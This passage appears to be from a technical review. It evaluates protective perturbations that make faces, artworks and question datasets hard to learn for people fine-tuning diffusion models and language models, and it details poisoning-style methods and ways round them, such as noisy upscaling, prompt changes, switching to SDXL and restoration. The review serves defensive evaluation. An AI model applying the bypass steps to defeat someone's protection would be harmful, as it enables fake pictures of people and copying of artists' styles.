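Since an adversary can always keep using its original model, a useful certificate would have to limit the usable contribution $U(b)$ for a stated class of starting weights and recipes.

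Certifying a limit is feasible for a very restricted adversary, who freezes known features and trains one linear layer with cross-entropy and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The training loss then has a single minimum, so every fully converged run reaches the same model, whatever the random seed or learning rate. The owner can compute that model to any desired precision and measure its clean accuracy. The guarantee no longer holds if the adversary stops early, changes the penalty, compresses the pictures or unfreezes a layer.

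## Image generators fine-tuned on a person's or an artist's pictures

An image generator's output has no correct answer, so a tester can't count errors the way they can when a classifier labels a sparrow "finch". If someone fine-tunes a generator on four selfies and asks for the same person on a beach, the picture may be sharp but show a stranger, or it may be blotchy but show a face that friends would recognise. Clean test accuracy can't measure these differences, and the measures used instead often disagree.

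### Fine-tuning on four pictures

Most tests use Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent code, and can turn the code back into a picture. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the code at a random strength $t$. The model $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy code $z_t$ and a text prompt $c$:

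$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|_2^2$$

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts in many small steps.

DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, ties a new subject to a rare word. The adversary pairs every picture of the person with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person" and minimises the loss above. Training on only a few pictures can make the model worse at generating other people, so DreamBooth adds a second loss term for pictures that the original model generated from "a photo of person". *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) trains on four pictures for 1,000 steps, which takes 15 minutes on an A100 GPU. Adversaries can also train only a LoRA adapter, or use Textual Inversion, which learns a vector for the new word and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

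Anti-DreamBooth protects pictures with noise that raises the generator's loss, much as error-maximising noise does for classifiers. Its best algorithm, ASPL, repeats three steps:

1. The program copies the surrogate and fine-tunes the copy on clean pictures of the person.
2. It adjusts the perturbations to raise the copy's loss on the pictures that the owner wants to publish.
3. It fine-tunes the surrogate itself on the newly protected pictures, as the adversary would.

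Le and colleagues count the protection as successful if the generated pictures look terrible, contain no recognisable person, or show the wrong person. The first outcome is less useful than the other two to someone who wants to prevent fake pictures of herself, because a terrible picture can still show her face.

### What to measure

For faces, Le and colleagues report an identity score and a failure rate, which is the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds no face. The identity score is the cosine similarity between a face recogniser's features for a generated face and the person's average features in real pictures. They tested 50 people from each of two datasets. On VGGFace2, ASPL raised the failure rate from 7% to 63% and lowered the identity score from 0.63 to 0.33. On CelebA-HQ, the failure rate rose only from 10% to 31%, and the identity score fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

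Each number can mislead on its own. The identity score covers only pictures with a detected face, so it would not change if a protection ruined nine pictures in ten and left the tenth perfect. The failure rate ignores whose face appears. When Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, tested a protection called AdvDM, the failure rate fell from 14% to 8%, as if the protection had helped the adversary, but the identity score fell from 0.47 to 0.25. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, combine the two numbers for each person:

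$$\text{face score} = (1-\text{failure rate})\times\text{identity score}$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures, usually real and generated ones. A standard network describes each picture by 2,048 features, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

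A covariance matrix of this size has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but 16 pictures can vary in at most 15 directions. Park and colleagues therefore pool 320 generated pictures from 20 people. Pooling changes the scale of the results. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) pools 1,000 generated pictures and reports an FID of 53 for unprotected fine-tuning on CelebA-HQ, while Xu and colleagues, who average over individuals, get 172. Pooled FID is also a poor measure of identity. Park and colleagues compare the generated pictures with real pictures of people outside the test, so a generator that replaced each person with a plausible stranger could still score well.

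For art, the usual measure is CSD, the cosine between style features of the generated pictures and the artist's own. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) used it on 30 artists, with three to five works each. The score was 0.28 after training on unprotected works, but 0.47 with the protection PhotoGuard, 0.36 with Glaze, 0.33 with CAAT and 0.32 with Anti-DreamBooth. It is more likely that the training recipe learned the styles poorly from clean works, or that CSD responds to something other than style, than that these four of the six protections improved the imitation. Either problem also makes it hard to interpret the best result, 0.23 for the paper's own method. The evidence from five cartoon styles is clearer, because the score fell from 0.44 to 0.25.

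Human judgement can separate quality from identity if the tester asks about both. Le and colleagues showed 40 people six generated pictures of each of 50 subjects. On average, ASPL reduced the number of good-quality pictures from 4.72 to 0.42 and the number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16. About 7% of the pictures still looked good, and 19% still showed the right person. (Jia and colleagues asked ten people to rate distortion on a five-point scale, which doesn't measure whether the face is the right one.)

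The average also understates what an adversary can get, because generating another picture takes almost no effort. If each picture independently had a 19% chance of showing the right person, 20 attempts would produce at least one such picture 99% of the time. A tester should therefore report the best of a fixed number of pictures as well as the average, and have people or a second face recogniser judge the chosen picture.

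### Eight protections and no stable ranking

*Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, July 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering eight methods on 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 groups of artworks from WikiArt. Each group had four pictures to protect and four clean ones for reference, and the noise sizes ranged from 4/255 to 16/255.

The table shows the results for faces. BRISQUE and LIQE are automatic quality scores that need no reference picture. Stronger protection should raise FID and BRISQUE and lower LIQE.

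| Protection | FID | BRISQUE | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199.9 | 9.8 | 2.922 |
| MetaCloak | 381.3 | 10.5 | 1.191 |
| Mist | 379.1 | 16.9 | 1.756 |
| SDS | 374.7 | 18.0 | 1.806 |
| PhotoGuard | 362.6 | 19.9 | 1.986 |
| SimAC | 362.5 | 12.8 | 1.048 |
| ASPL | 356.4 | 6.2 | 1.015 |
| AdvDM | 344.2 | 3.2 | 1.041 |
| FSMG | 328.9 | −3.2 | 1.030 |

BRISQUE and LIQE rank the eight methods in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.90. PhotoGuard is the strongest by BRISQUE and the weakest by LIQE. Training on pictures protected with ASPL, AdvDM or FSMG even gives better pictures, by BRISQUE, than training on clean ones. This probably reflects the limits of BRISQUE, an older measure designed for natural photographs, more than the effect of those protections.

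The ranking also changes with the subject and the noise size. MetaCloak has the highest FID on faces but the fifth-highest on artworks, where SDS has the highest. SimAC does best on most quality measures at a noise size of 4/255, and MetaCloak does best at 16/255. Results also vary widely from person to person, which Ye and colleagues attribute mainly to how sensitive DreamBooth is to its training pictures.

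They conclude that no method is best on every measure. However, none of their measures compares the generated face with the real person's, or the generated style with the artist's, so the study can't show which method best protects the person or the artist.

### The latest results

The paper by Park and colleagues, from November 2026, measures identity and style. Earlier methods optimise the protective noise separately for each picture, which took 92 seconds for Anti-DreamBooth and 28 minutes for MetaCloak. The paper's method trains a diffusion model once to generate the noise, then protects each picture in about one second. Its training objective pushes the surrogate model's prediction errors in the same direction for every picture.

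The adversary trains a rank-4 LoRA adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four protected pictures, for 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and generates 16 pictures per subject. Across 20 people, the average face score was 0.443 without protection, 0.151 with PhotoGuard (the best of nine older methods), and 0.061 with the new method. For 20 artists, the style score was 0.379 without protection, 0.254 with PhotoGuard, and 0.156 with the new method.

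Further tests used ten of the people. The table's first row gives the matched control for each kind of cleaning. Noisy upscaling adds random noise to a picture and rebuilds it with a generative model. SDXL is a larger generator with a different autoencoder.

| Protection | No cleaning | JPEG, quality 75 | Noisy upscaling | SDXL, no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.662 |
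| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.687 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.701 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.693 |
| New method | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.411 | 0.461 |

JPEG compression removes nearly all of PhotoGuard's effect but little of the new method's, whose training included compressed pictures. Noisy upscaling defeats every method. On SDXL, the older methods have no effect, and the new one lowers the face score by about 30%. An adversary can therefore avoid most of these protections by choosing a newer generator, without cleaning the pictures.

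The published noise sizes need checking before anyone compares these results with those of Ye and colleagues. Both groups report PSNR, a measure of how close a protected picture is to its original, and the typical change per pixel value follows from it:

$$\text{typical change} = 255\times10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

For ASPL at 16/255, Ye and colleagues report a PSNR of 27.1, which means a typical pixel change of 11.2, or 70% of the limit. For the same method at 12/255, Park and colleagues report 34.8, which means a typical change of 4.6, or 39% of the limit. The percentages probably differ because Park and colleagues measure pixels on the scale from −1 to 1 that Stable Diffusion uses internally. Their 12/255 would then be 6/255 on the usual scale, and the typical change would be 77% of the limit.

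The groups might get different results even with equal noise. SDS nearly doubled FID in the July 2025 study, but in the newer one it lowered FID slightly and left the face score above the unprotected level.

### Adapters, prompts and training steps

Protective noise computed for full fine-tuning also works against methods that train fewer parameters. Le and colleagues found that ASPL lowered the identity score from 0.52 to 0.23 for LoRA and from 0.50 to 0.12 for Textual Inversion. Both drops are proportionally larger than the drop for full DreamBooth training. In the classifier tests, by contrast, freezing early layers often helped the adversary.

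The prompt can matter more than the adapter. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA-HQ faces with "a photo of sks person" and generated pictures with that prompt and with "a dslr portrait of sks person". These are the identity scores:

| Protection | Training prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.364 |
| Mist | 0.516 | 0.368 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.452 | 0.328 |
| DisDiff | 0.241 | 0.322 |
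| DLADiff | 0.096 | 0.264 |

Switching from the training prompt to the new one weakens the likeness when the pictures are unprotected, but strengthens it when they are protected with DisDiff or DLADiff. DLADiff reduces the identity score by 83% with the training prompt and by 27% with the new one. The effect of switching prompts varies with the base model. In tests by Le and colleagues, it lowered ASPL's face-detection failure rate from 80% to 17% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but raised it from 63% to 76% on version 2.1. Since an adversary can type any prompt, the tester should search over prompts as well as training recipes.

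A test that changes the training prompt also needs a control run on unprotected pictures. When Le and colleagues trained on protected pictures with the "dslr portrait" prompt and generated with "a photo of sks person", only 7% of the generated pictures lacked a face, but the identity score was 0.15, so the generator was producing clear faces of someone else. The protection may have worked, or the model may have tied the person to the training prompt. The paper has no result for unprotected pictures that would show which. The rare word in the prompt can also be a poor choice. Park and colleagues replaced "sks" for the newer generators because those generators' text encoders associate it with a rifle.

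Very few studies have tested how protection changes with the number of training steps. Studies have used 300, 400 or 1,000 steps, but their learning rates also differ, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. The results do show that the training settings matter. With Anti-DreamBooth noise on VGGFace2, 37% of generated pictures had a detectable face under the 1,000-step settings of Le and colleagues, compared with 68% under the 400-step settings of Jia and colleagues, which have a learning rate ten times higher.

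*Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) plots LIQE, an image-quality score, during training, but not identity, so it is unclear whether a protected run produces a recognisable face early on, as some classifiers reach high clean accuracy early on. An adversary could easily exploit such a stage by looking at a few pictures from each checkpoint, without labelled test data. To check for it, a tester could save a checkpoint every 50 or 100 steps and report the best face score.

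### Protected and clean pictures of one person

Le and colleagues also tested mixed training sets, replacing protected pictures with clean ones while keeping the total at four. The last column is the average identity score multiplied by the share of pictures with a face.

| Protected | Clean | Failure rate | Identity score | Approximate face score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
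| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.59 |

When half the pictures are protected, the face score recovers more than half of the drop that full protection caused, though the paper describes the defence as still effective. With three clean pictures, almost no protection remains.

The experiment has no control fine-tuned on the clean pictures alone, so it doesn't show whether the protected pictures helped the adversary, hindered it or had no effect. With so few pictures, the result must also depend on which ones are clean, so the tester should repeat the experiment with different pictures left clean. With four pictures, there are four ways to choose one clean picture and six ways to choose two.

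### Why the prompt learns the wrong thing

Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to a latent mismatch, in which the noise moves a picture's internal representation away from the concept in the prompt. When the adversary trains the model on such a picture with the prompt "a photo of sks person", the model ties "sks" to the noise pattern, which is easier to learn than the face, so the prompt then produces the pattern instead of the person.

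The evidence comes from CLIP, which places pictures and text in a shared space. Protection moved portraits away from descriptions of a person in that space and made a CLIP-based classifier more likely to label them "noise". Random noise of the same size did not harm fine-tuning. The CLIP results support the idea only indirectly, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder but trains on codes from its own autoencoder, not on CLIP's picture features.

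Xu and colleagues tested the autoencoder itself by encoding and decoding each picture and measuring how much the result differed from the input. The perceptual difference was 0.032 for clean CelebA-HQ pictures and 0.119 for pictures protected with AdvDM, so the code no longer described even the protected picture accurately. Protected pictures also raised the training loss, by 25% for Anti-DreamBooth.

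A higher prediction error alone does not explain the protection. Park and colleagues compared several objectives. The one that raised the error the most lowered the face score only from 0.406 to 0.346. Their own objective raised the error less but gave all the pictures' errors a common direction, and the face score dropped to 0.069. This is consistent with the model learning a shared wrong pattern.

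If the account is right, protection shifts the pictures' features without removing the information about the person. The best evidence is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues left the protected pictures untouched and changed only the prompts, using separate words for the noise and the person. The identity score rose from −0.27 to 0.16, and the quality score from −0.43 to 0.04. The pictures therefore contained more information about the person than ordinary fine-tuning had extracted.

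Face recognition provides a second check. Jia and colleagues compared the face features of protected pictures with those of the originals and found a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 for Mist, Anti-DreamBooth, DisDiff and Anti-Diffusion. These protections barely affect generators that copy a face from a single picture without fine-tuning, because such generators use the face features directly. DLADiff adds a second layer of noise against face recognisers, which reduces the similarity to about 0.09 or less.

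### How much of the likeness comes back

With all their countermeasures, Liu and colleagues raised both identity and quality scores above those from ordinary training on clean pictures for all seven protections they tested. That comparison can mislead, because their restoration also improves clean pictures. After the same treatment, unprotected pictures scored 0.14 for identity and 0.54 for quality, while protected pictures scored 0.09 to 0.38 for identity and 0.58 to 0.67 for quality.

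The restored quality is convincing, but the amount of identity recovered is uncertain. Protection should not improve the likeness, so identity scores far above the matched control suggest a lot of random variation, and the test covered only four people. The identity scale is also puzzling, since ordinary training on clean pictures scored −0.13, while Le and colleagues got 0.63 with a similar recipe and a closely related measure.

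In June 2026, Xu and colleagues published a two-stage method with more reliable numbers. They fine-tuned with DreamBooth on five pictures of each of 50 people, with protective noise of up to 16/255, and applied the same restoration to unprotected pictures as a control. The table gives the identity scores.

| Protection | Not restored | Restored | Below restored control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.465 | 0.480 | – |
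| PhotoGuard | 0.316 | 0.449 | 0.031 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.256 | 0.452 | 0.028 |
| AdvDM | 0.246 | 0.369 | 0.111 |
| SimAC | 0.284 | 0.450 | 0.030 |
| DisDiff | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.013 |

For four of the five protections, the identity score comes within about 0.03 of the control. The fifth, AdvDM, keeps roughly half its effect. Recovery doesn't always require an elaborate method. Adding random noise to the Anti-DreamBooth pictures raised the score from 0.256 to 0.436.

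Recovery was less complete with Textual Inversion. AdvDM lowered the CLIP similarity between generated and real faces from 0.728 to 0.621, and restoration raised it only to 0.660. An adversary who can run DreamBooth has little reason to use Textual Inversion instead, so the DreamBooth figures are the better guide to what these protections can withstand.

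## Language and vision-language models

A DreamBooth adversary needs the owner's four pictures because the image generator wasn't trained on pictures of her face. An adversary fine-tuning a large language model often needs much less from an owner. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, InternVL, an open model that answers questions about pictures, got 97.5% of a set of school science questions right before fine-tuning and 99.0% afterwards. Protecting those questions can lower the adversary's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, because the adversary can always use the original model.

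A language model's accuracy on a task before fine-tuning may be anywhere from zero to nearly perfect, unlike that of an image classifier with a new last layer. The same drop in accuracy can therefore mean complete protection or almost none, depending on where the model started.

### Noise, inserted words and attention

A vision-language model such as InternVL cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, the unit of input that a language model reads. It combines these with the question's tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes an answer.

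MMGuard (Zhao et al., May 2026, revised November) adds noise of up to 8/255 to the picture and inserts a few words into the question, but leaves the answer unchanged. Both changes are meant to lower the training loss, as error-minimising noise does for classifiers.

The program can't change a word gradually as it can a colour value, so it uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible word would change the loss. It then runs the surrogate on each of the most promising words to get the actual loss. This last step is needed because an inserted word can change how the model splits the neighbouring text into tokens.

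Noise and words may not be enough against a model that already connects pictures with language, so MMGuard also tries to control the model's attention. In each layer, every token draws information from other tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Let $\bar A_k(S)$ be the average attention that a set of tokens $S$ pays to every token in layer $k$, and let $U_R$ be attention spread evenly over a target set $R$. The penalty for missing the target, averaged over a set of layers $K$, is

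$$\ell_{\text{mass}}(S,R)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U_R\,\|\,\bar A_k(S)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. If the tokens in $R$ share their attention equally, the penalty in a layer is minus the logarithm of the share they receive. It is 0.105 if they get 90% of the attention and 2.3 if they get 10%.

One version, BPH (bridge path hijack), uses three of these penalties. They push the answer's attention toward the inserted words and the most heavily altered patches, and the inserted words' attention toward those same patches. Another version, CRS (contrastive routing shift), only requires the answer's attention to differ between the protected and the clean input. Both have a "MAX" variant that raises the training loss instead of lowering it.

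As intended, the adversary's training loss with BPH and CRS often fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the loss on clean data, while the MAX variants kept it above the clean level. The ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, suggest that the noise contributes more to the protection than the words do. They also show that protection weakens substantially if the owner's program skips the simulated fine-tuning steps between updates.

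### The attention-shift theorem

Zhao and colleagues prove that BPH changes what the model attends to. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a penalty of at most $\eta$ for the attention from the answer to a target set $R$ on a protected example. If $\bar A_k^{\text{p}}$ and $\bar A_k^{\text{c}}$ are the answer's attention on the protected and the clean input, then

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\text{TV}\big(\bar A_k^{\text{p}},\bar A_k^{\text{c}}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\eta/2}$$

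The total variation distance TV is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other.

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that when the penalty is small, most of the answer's attention goes to $R$, with a share of at least $1-\sqrt{\eta/2}$. If $R$ consists of the inserted words, it is absent from the clean question, so all of that attention must go elsewhere. At $\eta=0.105$, at least 77% of the answer's attention moves. When $\eta$ is 2 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing.

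The theorem proves a feature shift but doesn't address accuracy. Once the inserted words are gone, attention may go to the part of the picture that contains the answer, and the model may well answer correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the protected examples have lost information, or even that the model does badly on clean ones.

The theorem also assumes that $\eta$ is small for the adversary's model. The owner optimises the perturbations to make $\eta$ small on her surrogates, but the adversary doesn't train for this. The paper shows attention maps for one representative example, and they move in the predicted direction, but it doesn't report $\eta$ for the adversary's models.

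The theorem is convincing only for the inserted words. The result for altered patches is much weaker because the proof sets the attention they receive in a clean picture to zero, on the convention that no patch counts as altered without noise. The clean picture still contains those patches, though. If a model attended equally to the same patch in both pictures, its attention would not have shifted, yet the formula would give the same lower bound.

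### The same drop, very different shares

Zhao and colleagues used nine open models and six sets of questions about pictures. In the no-box test, the owner computes the perturbations with Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4, and the adversary fine-tunes one of five other models. The table gives some results for BPH. TextVQA covers text in photographs, DocVQA scanned documents, VQA-RAD medical scans and RealWorldQA everyday scenes, and MMStar tests several kinds of visual reasoning.

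| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | BPH data | Drop (points) | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, RealWorldQA | 54.9% | 60.8% | 54.9% | 5.9 | 100% |
| InternVL, VQA-RAD | 53.9% | 59.2% | 55.4% | 3.8 | 72% |
| Gemma, MMStar | 43.3% | 51.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 | 71% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 63.0% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 6.0 | 36% |
| Gemma, TextVQA | 54.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% | 7.5 | 26% |
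| GLM, DocVQA | 0.0% | 76.5% | 68.5% | 8.0 | 10% |
| Llama, TextVQA | 14.5% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 6.0 | 9% |
| GLM, TextVQA | 0.0% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 3.0 | 4% |

BPH lowers InternVL's accuracy on RealWorldQA and Llama's on TextVQA by about the same amount. InternVL falls back to its starting accuracy, so the adversary gained nothing from the protected data, but Llama keeps 91% of its accuracy gain.

The drop from BPH stays between 3 and 8 points whether the model had 5 points to gain or 85. If BPH made the examples hard to learn from, a model with more to learn should lose more. Instead, BPH seems to subtract a roughly fixed amount from what the model ordinarily learns. For GLM, fine-tuning on clean data adds 48.7 points on average over the six datasets, and BPH removes 5.4 of them, or 11%.

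The 100% for InternVL is also the least certain figure in the table. According to an appendix, the RealWorldQA test set has only 153 questions, so the 5.9-point drop amounts to nine questions. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −5 to +17 points, and the 100% has a standard error of 96 percentage points. Llama's 9% has a standard error of only about 6 percentage points because its gain is much larger. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the interval for InternVL, but the paper reports only totals.

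The other test sets are small too, with 200 questions each for ScienceQA, TextVQA and DocVQA, 300 for MMStar and 451 for VQA-RAD. The paper gives no error bars and doesn't mention repeated seeds. Llama's 56.6% on RealWorldQA doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 153, so some scores may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't explain this.

In one comparison method, which added protective noise to the pictures but inserted no words, Llama's accuracy on RealWorldQA rose from 56.6% to 61.4%. Noise designed to prevent learning probably didn't improve Llama's accuracy, so the 4.8-point gain is more likely due to chance. Many of the drops credited to MMGuard are smaller than that, so they could also be due to chance.

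The results are still hard to dismiss as chance, because all four versions of MMGuard lowered accuracy on every model and dataset. The evidence is weaker than 120 separate comparisons would be, since the four versions share the same clean runs. The attention penalties also seem to contribute. For GLM, noise and words without the penalties lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average, compared with 5.4 for BPH. A control with random noise and random words would show how much of the 3.5-point drop any disturbance of that size would cause.

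### Starting scores of zero

Before fine-tuning, GLM gets 0.0% on TextVQA, DocVQA and VQA-RAD, but 88.5% on ScienceQA. Llama also gets 0.0% on VQA-RAD. Many VQA-RAD questions can be answered with yes or no, so a model that always answered "yes" would score well above zero.

The cause is probably the form of the answers. Except on the multiple-choice sets, an answer must exactly match a listed one, ignoring small differences in formatting. A model that answers "The sign says Main Street" gets no credit if the listed answer is "Main Street". The GLM model is also a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

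If so, much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning to answer briefly. BPH can't easily prevent that, because it leaves the answers unchanged, so every protected example still shows the model a short answer. The 4% for GLM on TextVQA may therefore understate how well BPH blocks the skill the owner cares about, reading text in photographs.

The tester can separate gains in answer format from gains in skill by first fine-tuning the model on short answers to unrelated questions and using its score afterwards as the baseline. If GLM then scored 75% on TextVQA, fine-tuning on the clean data would add only 10 more points, and BPH would have removed 3 of those 10, or 30%. A quicker check would be to ask for a short answer in the prompt or show the model a few examples.

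### Other recipes, cleaning and mixed data

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on MMGuard data in eight ways. Three used LoRA with ranks of 8, 16 and 64, and two used its variants QLoRA and DoRA. Of the other three, one trained only the projector (the part that converts image features into input for the language model), one trained the projector and a LoRA adapter, and one trained every weight. BPH and CRS both lowered accuracy under all eight, compared with the same recipe on clean data.

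The paper argues that training only the projector works badly for the adversary because the projector has too few weights to get around the protection. But the projector may also learn less from clean data, so only the comparison with the matched ceiling can support that argument. The appendix lists four learning rates and five training lengths for the adversary, but doesn't explain how the researchers chose among them.

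The cleaning tests do use matched controls. JPEG compression, blurring and simple changes to the text left gaps of up to about 11 points. Purifying the pictures with methods such as DiffPure reduced the gap to about 4 points, and paraphrasing or tidying the questions with a language model left a gap of 3 to 8 points. Compressing the pictures and tidying the text together reduced the gap to below 4 points on all three datasets tested.

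The paper takes this to mean that cleaning rarely removes the protection completely. But a 4-point gap on 200 questions is smaller than its standard error, so the results are also consistent with complete removal.

Adversarial training is a poor choice for this adversary. It closed the gap on RealWorldQA, but the model's accuracy was nearly 18 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on the protected data.

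Zhao and colleagues also varied the protection ratio from 0% to 100%. Accuracy stayed below the clean ceiling at nearly every ratio, and on TextVQA and DocVQA it fell as the ratio rose. They conclude that even partial protection disrupts fine-tuning, but the test can't support that conclusion without a clean-only control. At a ratio of 75%, only 200 of the 800 TextVQA training examples are clean, and a model fine-tuned on those 200 alone might also fall short of the ceiling.

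### Rewriting questions to do damage

For text-only data, *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses fluent rewrites instead of inserted words. A language model learns by trial and error to rewrite the questions, while the answers stay the same. The rewrites must read naturally, stay close to the original meaning, and make a model trained on them do badly on clean questions.

The first criterion is a degradation score. The program fine-tunes one copy of a surrogate on a batch of rewritten questions $\tilde B$ and another on the originals $B$, then compares their losses on clean questions that neither has seen:

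$$S_{\text{deg}}=L_{\text{eval}}\big(g_{\tilde B}\big)-L_{\text{eval}}\big(g_{B}\big)$$

The score measures the harm to the adversary directly, which error-minimising noise does not. It is the loss after training on the rewrites minus the loss after training on the originals, so losses of 1.30 and 1.10 give a score of 0.20. The program generates four rewrites of each batch and rewards the most damaging ones, with penalties if their naturalness or their similarity in meaning to the originals falls below 0.9.

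The simulated adversary takes only one LoRA step, and the program usually measures the loss on just eight clean questions. A rewrite that does harm after one step might not do so after hundreds.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three seeds. The random-token column shows a control in which the group added five random tokens to the end of each question.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Random tokens | TextCloak | Share of gain removed by TextCloak |
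|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 37.7% | 411% |
| MATH | 20.7% | 38.5% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 22% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 47.9% | 39.9% | 72% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 43% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% | 118% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 62.8% | 41.2% | 705% |

On ARC-Challenge and MedQA, fine-tuning on data protected by TextCloak leaves the model far worse than it was before. The adversary can go back to the original model, though. On ARC-Challenge, it then loses only the 13.2 points that clean data would have added, instead of the 54.2 it would lose by keeping the fine-tuned model. On MATH, where fine-tuning on clean data adds the most, the adversary keeps 78% of the gain despite TextCloak.

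HumanEval and MedQA are poor benchmarks for measuring how well a method removes the gain, because the gain on both is so small that even random tokens remove all of it. The HumanEval test set also has only 32 problems, so each is worth 3.1 points.

TextCloak usually worked on other models as well, but random tokens remained a strong baseline. In 3 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, they lowered scores more than TextCloak did. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 74.2% on ARC-Challenge after clean training, 59.7% with TextCloak and 51.2% with random tokens.

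Answer format is again a likely problem. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 scored 18.6% on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, five standard errors below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Phi-4 also scored 16 points higher on RACE after training on data with an older text protection than after training on clean data, which suggests that the clean-data score was too low to serve as a ceiling.

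### Did the rewrites change the questions?

When Zhao and colleagues removed the reward for degradation and trained the rewriter only to stay faithful and natural, MedQA accuracy after fine-tuning on its output was still just 47.0%. Most of the fall from 67.3% to 41.2% therefore happened without any attempt to protect the data. On ARC-Challenge, removing the reward raised accuracy from 42.7% to 74.4%, so it clearly matters there.

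Some rewritten questions may no longer match their answers. The program changes only the question, but the similarity score compares the question, options and answer as one piece of text. Changing one symptom or adding "not" could therefore make the listed answer wrong while hardly lowering the score. The adversary would then train on some wrong labels.

The human evaluation is evidence against this. Three people and three language models rated 20 examples from each dataset for how well a person could still use them. They gave the rewrites 2.91 out of 3, compared with 2.99 for the originals. In the paper's example, the rewriter added "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem without changing the answer.

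A direct test is to give both the original and the rewritten questions to a strong model that has not trained on them. If it gives the listed answer to 90% of the originals but only 60% of the rewrites, the rewriter has damaged the questions. That would also be a problem for the owner, who wants people to be able to use them.

### Why a little protected text did so much harm

TextCloak behaves very differently from most image protections in a mixed training set. With 200 protected and 800 clean examples, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 49.2%, compared with 91.7% when all 1,000 were clean. On MedQA, the corresponding figures were 31.3% and 63.9%. The paper again reports no clean-only control, but a shortage of clean examples can't explain the 49.2% on ARC-Challenge, because the original model scores 78.7% before any fine-tuning.

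The result was similar when the clean examples came from other datasets on the same subjects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an adversary can't overcome the protection by adding clean text. However, a company that tests its sources one at a time would soon find and drop one that lowers its score by 40 points.

The group also tried LoRA with a higher rank, QLoRA, DoRA, full fine-tuning and a soft prompt, which trains a short list of numbers placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. TextCloak did the most damage with the soft prompt and relatively little with full fine-tuning, so an adversary with enough compute has a reason to train every weight.

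Paraphrasing, changes to letter case and punctuation, and adversarial training did not remove the protection, although adversarial training helped the adversary most. Paraphrasing can also lower accuracy by itself. When an untrained rewriter paraphrased clean ARC-Challenge questions, accuracy after fine-tuning dropped from 91.9% to 81.8%.

*Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (2026) describes *Disclaimer Injection*, which makes text hard to learn by triggering behaviour that language models acquire in alignment training, the stage that teaches them to be helpful and avoid harm. The method needs no access to the adversary's model, and the paper reports large reductions in learning across several model families and fine-tuning methods. A good test would include a base model, which has had no alignment training, and an adversary who searches the text for disclaimers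 and deletes them.

### Blocking a skill and blocking wording

MMGuard and TextCloak are meant to stop a model from getting better at a task, but a novelist may care more about whether a model can reproduce her sentences. A model can do either without the other. For example, it can learn to solve equations from a textbook without being able to quote a page of it.

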